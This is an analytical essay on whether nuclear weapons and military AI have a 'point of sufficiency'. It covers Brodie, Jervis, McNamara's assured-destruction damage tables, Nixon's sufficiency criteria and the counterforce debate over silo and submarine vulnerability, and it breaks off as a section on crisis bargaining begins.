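# Absolute weapons and relative advantages: whether military AI has a point of sufficiency

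## What it means for a weapon to be enough

A country that wants to deter a nuclear attack needs enough warheads to retaliate after suffering one. Suppose that 200 warheads landing on its cities would do the attacker more harm than any war could be worth. If the country can be sure of landing 200, a rival changes very little by doubling its own stockpile. By contrast, a country that wants to keep its neighbour's bombers out of its sky needs better aircraft and pilots than the neighbour has. When the neighbour buys a better fighter, the country's existing fleet becomes much less useful, even though the fleet itself is the same.

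A sufficiency point is the level of capability beyond which more adds no usable security, whatever the rival builds. A relative advantage is a lead over a rival, so it disappears when the rival catches up. This difference affects when a military competition can stop. Many strategists have held that nuclear weapons have a sufficiency point, while many writers on artificial intelligence hold that AI has none. One of them, Kenneth Payne, argues that the side with the best algorithm wins.

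### Brodie's argument of 1946

The nuclear side of the contrast goes back to Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor who was working on naval theory when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he set that work aside and began a book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon*. He edited it and wrote two of its chapters.

Brodie first argued that any defence against atomic bombs would be too weak. Earlier defences had not needed to be perfect. On 28 August 1944, the best day for British defenders against the German V-1 flying bomb, they shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic, surviving Londoners would not have thought the record good. Conventional bombing also required the same aircraft to fly repeated raids, so a defender who shot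 down more than about a tenth of them each time could eventually stop the campaign. With an atomic bomb on board, a single flight is worth the loss of the aircraft. An attacker who has 5,000 bombs and needs 500 hits can lose nine in ten and still succeed.

Owning more bombs than the enemy no longer guarantees victory. A country has a limited number of cities, and once an attacker has destroyed those of more than about 100,000 people, each further bomb does far less damage. If 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, Brodie wrote, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000.

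He did not expect governments to stop at 2,000. Nobody could know the critical level exactly in advance, so a prudent government would build past it, and governments would also want the political capital of a bigger number. Governments may therefore keep building after they reach a sufficiency point.

"Absolute" here describes a weapon whose deterrent value depends little on how many the rival has. Such a weapon need not always win or make war impossible, and Brodie did not believe that the bomb had made war impossible. He also thought that some comparisons between forces still mattered. In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he allowed that one power might gain an enormous lead in the aircraft or rockets that carry the bombs, "at least up to a certain common level", beyond which further development might matter little. That is a sufficiency point for delivery vehicles,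 and he put it more tentatively than the one for bombs.

### Striking first and striking second

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called atomic bombs weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror". Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. An attacker who will lose its own cities gains little by destroying the victim's hours earlier. A good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, and so is the attacker's belief that there is a good chance. Brodie therefore concluded that the chief purpose of the armed forces, which had been to win wars, must from then on be to avert them.

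Deterrence here means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than its gains. Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* contrasts it with direct defence, in which an army holds a border. A country whose army is too weak to stop an invasion may still deter one if the invader expects to lose its own capital city in return.

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, usually meant to destroy the victim's weapons before they leave the ground. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving weapons. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, stressed the difference in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958. He complained that people measured deterrence by comparing numbers of bombers and rockets, even though one outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. In his view,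 even a large force might not deter an enemy if it could not retaliate after a first strike.

Counterforce means targeting the enemy's weapons, above all nuclear ones, rather than its cities. Strategists call the targeting of cities "countervalue", and the same warhead can be used for either purpose. Damage limitation means trying to reduce the harm a nuclear enemy could do, either by destroying its missiles before launch with counterforce strikes or by intercepting their warheads in flight.

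One can accept these terms and still reject Brodie's conclusion. Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, argued that deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that the United States is able and willing to strike first. Counterforce weapons provide the ability, while missile defence and civil defence are evidence of the willingness, since they improve the country's chances of surviving retaliation. Stewart also wanted a second-strike force, but as an addition. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the force is for. A fixed number of surviving warheads may be enough if the force only has to deter an attack on its owner, but a force meant to threaten a first strike has to grow as the rival builds more silos, because each new silo is another target.

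An arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons over several years, as when Britain and Germany built battleships before 1914. The term applies whether each side builds because the other does or for its own reasons.

### Damage that levels off, forces that survive

Sufficiency requires both that the damage a force can do levels off as its owner adds warheads and that enough of the force survives an attack. Brodie argued for both conditions, which makes them easy to confuse, but a country can meet either one without the other.

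The American bombers in the Philippines in 1941 show why a deterrent force must be able to survive a first strike. NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes how the US military sent a fleet of B-17s, its best bombers, to Clark Air Base and parked them wing tip to wing tip to keep the taxiways clear for a quick departure. Planners hoped the aircraft would deter Japan. According to the notes, they instead made an attractive target and tempted Japan to strike first. The bombers were conventional, but nuclear warheads lined up the same way would have been just as vulnerable.

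Brodie wrote that the country's most urgent military problem was to survive a far worse Pearl Harbor. He wanted a separate retaliatory force on many widely scattered reservations, with bombs and aircraft underground, its own communications, and a commander who could act even if the capital was destroyed. By 1961 the idea was official policy. President Kennedy's budget message that year, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Human Factor Deterrence* (1964), called for retaliatory forces able to survive a first strike, penetrate the attacker's defenses, and inflict "unacceptable loss." His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, later quantified that loss.

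A short piece of algebra in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper mainly about AI, helps to keep the two conditions apart. An attacker is considering a disarming strike. With probability $\pi$ the strike works and wins a prize worth $V$. Otherwise retaliation costs the attacker $D$. The attacker pays a cost $I$ either way. If waiting is worth roughly zero, the attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when

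$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

$V^*$ is the prize at which striking just breaks even, so a higher $V^*$ makes the potential victim safer. With illustrative values of $I = 1$ and $D = 100$, any prize worth more than about 12 justifies a strike that has a 90 per cent chance of working. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 910. Doubling the damage to 200 raises the two thresholds to about 23 and 1,810. But at $\pi = 1$ the term with $D$ vanishes, so the threat of retaliation does not deter an attacker who is certain of preventing it, however much damage it would have done.

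Extra warheads raise $D$ until the damage levels off. They may also lower $\pi$, because a bigger force can be harder to destroy, and once the damage has levelled off this is the only effect they can still have in the formula. Suppose a country needs 200 warheads to reach their targets. If half of its force would survive an attack and four in five of the survivors would get through the defences, it has to own 500. If the rival then improves its missiles until only a tenth would survive, it has to own 2,500.

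The number of weapons that must arrive is therefore absolute in Brodie's sense, but the number a country must own depends on its rival's efforts, unless it can keep its weapons where those efforts make little difference, for instance on submarines that nobody can find. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who held that a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one, attached the same condition. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as saying that comparisons of force become irrelevant if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence. Much of the quarrel over nuclear superiority is about whether any state can launch such an attack.

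### AI as an enabling technology

This arithmetic does not carry over directly to AI, because AI does not come in countable units as warheads do. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. He called it an enabler, meaning a general-purpose technology with many applications. He said its military uses include steering uncrewed vehicles, sorting information and helping to run a battle. The image-recognition methods that tag holiday photographs can also pick out objects in drone video, which was the aim of the US military's Project Maven.

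It is hard to ask how much AI in general is enough to deter an attack, just as it would be with electricity. The question makes more sense for a particular use, and the answer probably varies. Software that flies a fighter has to beat the software in the other fighter, so how good it needs to be depends on the opponent. Software that checks whether a retaliatory missile is ready to launch only has to do that reliably, and a rival's better version does not make it worse.

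Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly and leave innovators with little first-mover advantage if commercial research drives it. If the important applications come out of defence laboratories, he expected rivals to find them harder to copy. In either case, inventing a technology first may not give a country much advantage by itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its aircraft as spotters for battleships, and the Japanese and American navies later turned carriers into mobile airfields.

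His article covers only narrow AI, systems built for a single task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Much of the later argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The contrast with nuclear weapons is extreme for these systems. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser of a race to AGI has no second strike, because the winner dominates it in every domain, and a player who waits does not lower the risk of catastrophe. However, this domination is an assumption of the model, and most of the conclusion depends on it.

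Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review collects familiar objections to the comparison: AI is software and hard to detect, private firms lead its development, it changes fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Most scholars in the review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, but they accept that an arms race in its military applications is possible. Hatz still found the comparison useful where it does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. It provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to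 lock in American dominance.

The idea that AI lacks a sufficiency point fits this second kind of use because it is about a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. But it depends on an accurate account of nuclear weapons.

Sufficiency may also be harder to recognize with AI than with nuclear weapons. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, but probably nothing comparable would reveal a rival's first superintelligence. Brodie thought governments could not locate the critical number of bombs precisely, but with AI they might not even know whether they or their rivals had crossed a threshold.

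AI may also weaken the case that a nuclear arsenal can be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, which would raise $\pi$ in the formula above. The Modern War Institute essay treats that danger as serious but says AI will probably also help conceal these weapons, through decoys and false signals, so a decisive lead in finding them might not last.

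Two questions remain. Does the contrast between absolute and relative weapons explain why states and firms race in AI, or would they race anyway, as the nuclear superpowers kept building bombs long after each had 2,000? And is there any level of AI capability at which a country would be just as safe if its rival pulled ahead?

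## The case that a retaliatory nuclear force has a point of sufficiency

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave Brodie's argument its best-known later form in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy those cities even if it loses every battle. When both sides can do this, Jervis argued, winning the war no longer protects either of them, and neither can regain that protection by fighting better or buying more weapons.

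He expected that, as a result, the nuclear powers would avoid war with one another, crises would be rare, the status quo would be fairly easy to keep, and the outcome of a dispute would depend little on who had more warheads. A decade earlier, in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter", he had argued that a larger arsenal helps only if it lets its owner limit the damage of a war. Otherwise, both governments risk losing their countries, and the one that cares more about the issue is more likely to hold out.

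Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear weapons are not better if fewer are enough. Much of his case, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) and later essays, is that an attacker can easily judge the risk of nuclear retaliation. A general staff planning a conventional war has to estimate who will win, and it can persuade itself that its own side will. A government considering an attack on a nuclear power only has to judge whether some warheads might reach it in retaliation. As long as it can't disarm its opponent with a first strike, it can misjudge the number by a factor of three and still make the same decision.

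Charles Glaser, another political scientist, worked out how this should affect arms competition. He started from the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Suppose two countries each have 500 warheads on submarines that the other cannot find, and each needs to be able to land 200 in retaliation. If one buys 500 more, the other can still land its 200 and has no reason to respond. If the first instead buys missile defences or a way to track submarines, the second has to respond. In *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990), Glaser therefore recommended that the United States keep its retaliatory forces and forgo the weapons that threatened the Soviet Union's.

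This argument is partly a prediction and partly advice, and the advice can be sound even if the prediction fails. Jervis knew that the superpowers had gone on building, and in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) he criticized American officials for treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. The build-up counts against the prediction that governments will notice when they have enough, but it does not show whether the extra weapons made anyone safer. Luebkemeier (2025) still defends the theory, arguing that new technology is unlikely to end mutual assured destruction as long as each side's surviving forces can do devastating damage.

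Unlike Jervis, Waltz and Glaser, Robert McNamara needed an exact figure for "enough", because he was buying missiles as defence secretary from 1961 to 1968.

### McNamara's percentages

Assured destruction was the planning standard for how much damage American retaliation must be able to inflict after a Soviet surprise attack. McNamara changed the figures several times. In a draft memorandum to the president in December 1963, he used 30 per cent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and 150 cities. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he used 55 million people (a little under a quarter of the population projected for 1970) and more than two-thirds of industry. Early in 1965 he told Congress that the standard was a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered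 it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

In between, he declined to give a figure. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) that the United States "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction was required, though it must be able to inflict that much whatever the cost.

Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. Their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises, called the percentage standard a judgement that the secretary had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. McNamara had written in 1964 that nobody could answer the question precisely and that his level seemed a reasonable assumption.

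His analysts could calculate the damage more systematically than they could judge what would deter. The table, from the 1964 Department of Defense memorandum, assumes one-megaton warheads aimed to kill as many people as possible, a Soviet population of 240 million and little protection from fallout. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead | Industry added (percentage points) |
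|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 | 9 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 38,000 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 23,000 | 1 |

The share of Soviet industry destroyed levels off at about 400 warheads. Going from 200 to 400 warheads destroys another 9 per cent of Soviet industry, but going from 400 to 800 destroys only 3 per cent more, and so does going from 800 to 1,600.

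The deaths behave differently. Each doubling adds between 21 and 26 million, including the last one. A logarithm fits the figures well. If $D$ is deaths in millions and $n$ the number of warheads delivered, then roughly

$$D(n) \approx 25 + 23\log_2\left(\frac{n}{100}\right).$$

On this curve, once $n$ warheads have landed, one more kills about $33/n$ million people, which is some 83,000 when $n$ is 400 and 21,000 when it is 1,600. The returns fall steadily from the start, with no sudden drop at 400. Anyone who wants to stop there therefore has to make at least one of two arguments, both of which McNamara and his analysts made: that 68 million deaths would already deter any Soviet government, or that another 26 million are not worth the cost of 400 more delivered warheads.

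The distribution of industry and people among Soviet cities explains the shape. The ten largest cities held a quarter of the country's industry and 8 per cent of its people, and the 200 largest held 73 per cent of the industry and 30 per cent of the people. An attacker striking cities in order of size would soon have few factories left to hit, but many people would remain in smaller and smaller towns. After about 850 delivered warheads, the next town would have fewer than 20,000 inhabitants.

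According to the State Department, Enthoven and Smith published a later version of the estimates, in which the first 100 warheads account for more of the damage. They kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred warheads kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. McNamara gave Congress the same figures in his annual statements, so critics could dispute them at the time.

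The estimates were less precise than they looked. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, figures that match neither column of the 1964 table. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists McNamara's 400 megatons alongside General Maxwell Taylor's view in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would be enough, and President Carter's query in 1977 about cutting each side to between 200 and 250 missiles and bombers. American air force personnel arrived at 311 weapons in 2010. Keith Payne (2016), a nuclear strategist and critic of minimum deterrence, reports that such estimates range from several weapons to hundreds.

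Payne (2012) had already complained that the method answers a very hard question with only "apparent mathematical precision". He is right about the threshold, because the table shows how many people would die, not what a Soviet leader would be willing to lose. But Waltz would reply that the threshold need not be exact if the force far exceeds any plausible one. In the same 1967 speech, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, which is more than five times the 400. Even if a leader were willing to lose 68 million people, it is hard to see what he would expect to gain from a war against that force.

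### Why more forces would not buy protection

The damage curve shows why extra retaliatory warheads add little to a threat. But the United States might still have wanted more forces to protect itself, so a sufficiency point also requires that such protection be impossible or far too expensive.

In the 1964 Department of Defense memorandum, McNamara's analysts estimated that a large Soviet attack in the 1970s that struck cities at once would kill 163 million of 210 million Americans. They also estimated the effect of several damage-limitation programmes. A national system of fallout shelters costing $5.2 billion would cut deaths to 120 million, and a five-year programme costing $30 billion, mostly for missile defence, would cut them to 78 million.

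The Soviet Union could also undo the improvement. McNamara wrote that it could stop the United States from saving more than about 80 per cent of its people just by adding missiles, which appeared to cost it substantially less than the defences cost the Americans. He saw that it had a motive to do so, because every American the defences saved made it harder for the Soviet Union to meet its own standard of assured destruction. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he rejected a major damage-limiting programme, which would have kept American deaths very low even against the heaviest possible attack. He judged that it would certainly be very expensive and was probably infeasible.

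These estimates support Jervis on the main point, because no budget that McNamara considered would have made a nuclear war survivable in any ordinary sense. The best evidence for the other side is the estimate that the $30 billion programme would reduce American deaths to 41 million if the Soviet Union held back its attack on cities until the United States had struck the remaining Soviet missiles. A government that thinks such a delay likely may consider the 122 million lives saved worth the money. McNamara kept some forces for that contingency, but warned that nobody could know how the Soviet Union would time its attacks.

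### A ceiling on the budget

McNamara used assured destruction as grounds for refusing weapons. The armed services proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, but he recommended $27.3 billion in the 1965 Department of Defense memorandum. He kept the number of Minuteman missiles, the main land-based missiles, at 1,000. He turned down full deployment of the Army's Nike-X missile defence, a new Air Force interceptor, and full development of a bomber that would have cost $8.9 billion for 200 aircraft.

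His case against the bomber shows how the standard worked. By his 1964 calculations, the missiles already authorised could absorb a Soviet first strike and then kill 105 million people if all of them were aimed at cities. Adding the bombers' 600 weapons would raise the deaths by 10 to 15 million and the industrial damage by a percentage point or two. He also compared the cost of attacking 150 Soviet cities with each type of weapon alone. Minuteman would cost $2.6 billion over five years, modified B-52 bombers $1.8 billion, and the new bomber at least $6 billion. These figures made the new bomber a bad purchase whether or not the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in bombers.

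The ceiling still depended on what the Soviet Union did. To cover the 150 cities, McNamara needed 540 Minuteman launchers against existing defences. If the Soviet Union built missile defences around 15 cities and aimed 300 missiles at the silos, he would need 950.

Submarines reduced this dependence. McNamara compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload that would both survive an attack and work. For the silo-based Minuteman II, the cost was $6.9 million after a light Soviet attack and $62 million after a heavy one. For the submarine-based Polaris, it was $31.8 million in either case. A country that relied on submarines paid more at the outset but could largely ignore its rival's missiles, as Glaser's argument requires.

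Planners also left a wide margin for error. According to *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a Department of Defense synopsis of McNamara's statements, he said that the force must be adequate under the worst wartime conditions one could reasonably assume. In 1966 the worst case included a very heavy Soviet missile defence. Partly as a hedge against it, he recommended missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. As a result, the number of American warheads kept growing even after the number of missiles stopped rising. Brodie had expected prudent governments to build past the critical level, and the standard that defined that level helped to justify exceeding it.

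### What the missiles were aimed at

McNamara measured American nuclear forces by their ability to destroy cities, but he did not plan to use them that way. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), at the University of Michigan, he had said that the goal in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces and not its civilian population. The speech caused a furor and he soon stopped stressing the idea, but counterforce attacks on military targets remained a large part of American war plans.

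He even had a reason for this in the damage table. After about 400 warheads on cities, the damage added by each further warhead fell quickly, so the 1964 Department of Defense memorandum advised against firing everything at cities if deterrence failed. Bombers sent against military targets would in any case kill about as many people, through fallout, as bombers sent against the remaining cities. He wanted some of the force to destroy any Soviet weapons that had not yet been launched.

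Assured destruction was therefore a rule about how much to buy. Targeting was a separate decision, and the military kept many more targets than the rule required. This weakens the claim that American governments ever believed in sufficiency as Jervis described it. They used sufficiency to settle budgets while still planning for a war in which the rival's forces mattered.

### Nixon's four criteria

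Soon after taking office in 1969, Richard Nixon said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority" or "parity". Michael Krepon explains why in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013). The administration was preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the Soviet Union would not negotiate on the basis that America was superior, but giving up superiority would anger sceptics at home. Nixon meant "sufficiency" to satisfy the hawks while he pursued an agreement.

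The president's decision, set out in the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), defined it for planning purposes by four requirements:

1. high confidence that the American second strike can deter an all-out surprise attack on US strategic forces;
2. no incentive for the Soviet Union to strike first in a crisis;
3. no Soviet ability to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than the Soviet Union would itself suffer;
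4. defences that hold the damage from small attacks or accidental launches to a low level.

The requirement about surprise attack is close to assured destruction but includes no percentages. It is also circular, because it defines sufficiency partly as a second strike that is "sufficient to deter".

A country's incentive to strike first depends on how its expected losses from striking compare with its expected losses from waiting. Soviet leaders who thought war was about to start might expect to lose 70 million people if they struck first and 120 million if they waited for the Americans to strike. Both figures far exceed McNamara's standard, but the leaders would still have a reason to strike first. The United States could reduce that incentive by making its own forces harder to destroy. It could also avoid threatening Soviet forces, which would make waiting less dangerous. Neither step requires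 more warheads than the Soviets have, so removing the incentive depends much more on how vulnerable both forces are than on their size.

The rule on comparative losses explicitly makes relative advantage matter again, and the 1964 tables show how demanding it could be. If 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each landed on the United States, they would kill 88 million Americans. To kill as many Soviet citizens, the United States would have to land somewhere between 400 and 800 of its one-megaton warheads. If 200 Soviet warheads landed, American deaths would reach 116 million, and matching them would take nearly 1,600. The Soviet warheads in this estimate are much bigger and Americans were more concentrated in large cities, so 100 extra Soviet warheads could require 800 or more extra American ones. Nixon's wording left some room, because it required only that the Soviet Union be unable to do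 "significantly" more harm. But under this rule a planner can no longer stop where the damage curve flattens, and the flatter the curve, the more warheads it takes to close a gap in deaths.

A defence against small attacks does not have to be judged against the whole Soviet arsenal, but its cost would rise as a smaller power such as China built more missiles. The ABM Treaty of 1972 later restricted missile defences and allowed little defence of this kind.

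When asked what sufficiency meant, David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, said that it was a good word to use in a speech but that beyond that "it doesn't mean a God-damned thing," Arms Control Wonk reports. His criticism was fair, because the four requirements set no number at which a programme had to stop, and Krepon notes that they did not prevent the United States from modernising its force. The government had doubts too. The National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities*, which ordered a study due by October 1969, asked what changes to the criteria the council should consider.

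Even so, they were still the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy in 1973, apart from directives for the SALT negotiations, according to the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169, a government review of the subject. The group classed them as acquisition policy, which McNamara's percentages had also been.

### Kissinger changes his mind

Notes to the minutes of the National Security Council (1969) record that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended seeking the council's endorsement of the criteria. In July 1974, by then also secretary of state, he seemed to dismiss relative measures altogether at a press conference in Moscow. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked. He also asked what it meant politically or militarily at such numbers of weapons, and what anyone could do with it.

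Kissinger's remark makes the same argument as Brodie's about 6,000 bombs and 2,000, and people who believe in a sufficiency point have quoted it ever since. Kissinger later regretted it, and in his memoir *Years of Upheaval* (1982) he attributed it to fatigue and exasperation. He wrote that the race was indeed futile if both sides kept the balance. But if the United States dropped out alone, he thought a younger group of Soviet leaders might eventually work out what to do with superiority, though he did not explain what that would be.

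Neither statement is strong evidence by itself. In 1974 Kissinger was defending arms talks that he was conducting, and by the end of the decade he was out of office and pressing for more defence spending. He made a more substantial objection in a speech in Brussels in September 1979, when he said that the European allies should stop asking for nuclear assurances that the United States could not mean, or should not carry out if it did. McNamara had counted on assured destruction to deter attacks on allies as well as on the United States. Kissinger doubted that the Soviet Union would believe the threat to retaliate for an attack on allies once carrying it out meant losing American cities, and the ability to land 400 more warheads on Soviet cities would not make that threat more believable.

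## The case that nuclear superiority never lost its value

When Kissinger asked in 1974 what anyone could do with strategic superiority, both superpowers were buying weapons that could do far more than retaliate. The United States was putting three warheads on each new Minuteman III missile and about ten on each new Poseidon submarine missile. The Soviet Union was preparing to deploy the SS-18, a huge missile that eventually carried ten warheads. Over the next decade and a half, the United States developed the MX and the Trident II, which were accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. During the same period, each navy hunted the other's submarines.

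The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. These totals include artillery shells, depth charges and other short-range weapons, so they are a poor guide to the long-range competition. The number of long-range American warheads more than doubled between 1970 and the late 1980s, while the total stockpile shrank. The Soviet Union eventually had more than 10,000 warheads on missiles that could reach the United States (Glaser and Fetter 2016). McNamara had thought that about 400 delivered megatons would be enough.

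Jervis called this competition illogical, and other writers blame the armed services and manufacturers that gained from it. Since the mid-2000s, several political scientists have argued instead that the competition made sense because retaliatory forces were less secure than Jervis and Waltz assumed. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the fullest case in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that a secure second-strike force is hard to build and that a rival's new technology can make it vulnerable, so a government that has one cannot stop competing.

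Asking whether the weapons could have done what their supporters wanted is more useful than citing the missile build-up, which is inconclusive on its own because either waste or prudence could have produced it.

### What accuracy did to missile silos

An underground silo protects a missile from all but a very close explosion. The textbook estimate of the chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

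$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

Here $R$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. CEP, or circular error probable, is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land, so when $R$ equals CEP, the chance of destroying the silo is a half.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 silos. The last two columns show the results if one warhead in five fails to arrive and failures are independent.

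| R/CEP | Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Silos left, one perfectly reliable warhead each | Silos left, one warhead each, one in five failing | Silos left, two warheads each, one in five failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 600 | 360 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 62 | 250 | 62 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 2 | 202 | 41 |

An attacker could also enlarge $R$ by using bigger bombs, but the radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the miss distance does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The first Polaris submarine missiles had a CEP of well over a kilometre. Public estimates for the Trident II, which entered service in 1990, are around 100 metres.

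Once warheads are this accurate, more silos survive because of mechanical failures than because of misses. Aiming a second warhead at each silo makes up for most of the failures, which was one reason to want several warheads on each missile. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s with about 3,000 warheads, enough to aim three at each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. Multiple warheads also give an advantage to the side that strikes first. At two warheads per silo, one missile carrying ten can threaten five silos, each of which may hold another ten-warhead missile.

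The defender can respond by strengthening the silos. If better concrete and shock absorbers reduce $R$ from three times the CEP to twice the CEP, the number of surviving silos rises from 2 to 62, assuming reliable warheads. If the attacker then reduces its miss distance by a third, the number falls back to 2, though neither side has added a warhead. The survival of a silo force therefore depends on a contest between the two sides' engineers, even if the number of warheads that must reach the enemy's cities is fixed.

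The formula still overstates the attacker's chances. It leaves out the risk that the first explosion at a silo will destroy the second incoming warhead. It also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos half an hour after the attacker launches, although the defender may have seen the attack coming and fired them. Even 41 surviving missiles with three warheads each could deliver more than 100 warheads to the attacker's cities. McNamara's analysts thought 200 one-megaton warheads would kill about a fifth of the Soviet population, but they left out fires. According to estimates that Glaser and Fetter cite, counting fires cuts the number to about 70, and to 40 for the United States. Each of the smaller warheads on a Minuteman III would do less damage, but an attacker could destroy 95 per cent of a silo force and still suffer a catastrophe.

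### Submarines and missiles on trucks

Strengthening silos could protect missiles only to a limited extent, so both superpowers also hid missiles. The case for sufficiency relied heavily on these hidden missiles, above all those on American Polaris submarines, which Soviet forces were unlikely to find.

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that Soviet planners had less reason for confidence. They hold that the United States had important and underrated success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit.

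At sea, concealment could take considerable effort. The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines through chains of microphones on the sea floor and sent attack submarines to follow the ones it heard. In 1978 the attack submarine USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic for 44 days. The Soviet navy built quieter submarines and gave them longer-range missiles so they could stay in defended waters near home. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to go into those waters after the submarines.

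The Soviet Union put some of its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. Glaser and Fetter, who are on the other side of the debate, accept Long and Green's finding that the United States invested heavily in intercepting radio signals from mobile missile units and located some of those units.

This evidence badly weakens the claim that a secure second strike is easy to get, but it doesn't show that either superpower could have disarmed the other. An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, which is much harder than following one submarine for six weeks.

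Green extended the argument to arms control in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He argues that American officials in the 1970s thought the nuclear balance could still shift and saw advantages in a treaty that limited the number of missiles. The Soviet Union was good at building missiles in quantity, while the United States led in accuracy, sensors and quiet submarines, which a numerical limit did not restrict. In Green's account, the SALT negotiations moved the competition to areas where the United States expected to do better. The same treaties look like acceptance of mutual vulnerability if one counts only launchers.

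In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that nuclear forces have become easier to find and destroy, because more accurate weapons make silos less protective and better remote sensing makes concealment harder. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. AI may make nuclear forces even easier to find by sorting through the images and signals that sensors collect.

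In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection is fair, and it suggests that sensing has not affected every country equally. Chinese submarines were reportedly about as noisy in the mid-2010s as Soviet ones had been in the 1970s. According to Glaser and Fetter, the Chinese submarines also had to sail for almost two weeks, through straits where American submarines could wait for them, before their missiles could reach the continental United States. A country with quiet submarines and easy access to open ocean may reach a point of sufficiency that its rival cannot.

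### Do bigger arsenals win crises?

Superiority might be useful even without a disarming strike, if it makes a government bolder in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown, bases his argument on brinkmanship, in which each government accepts some risk of nuclear war in the hope that the other will back down first.

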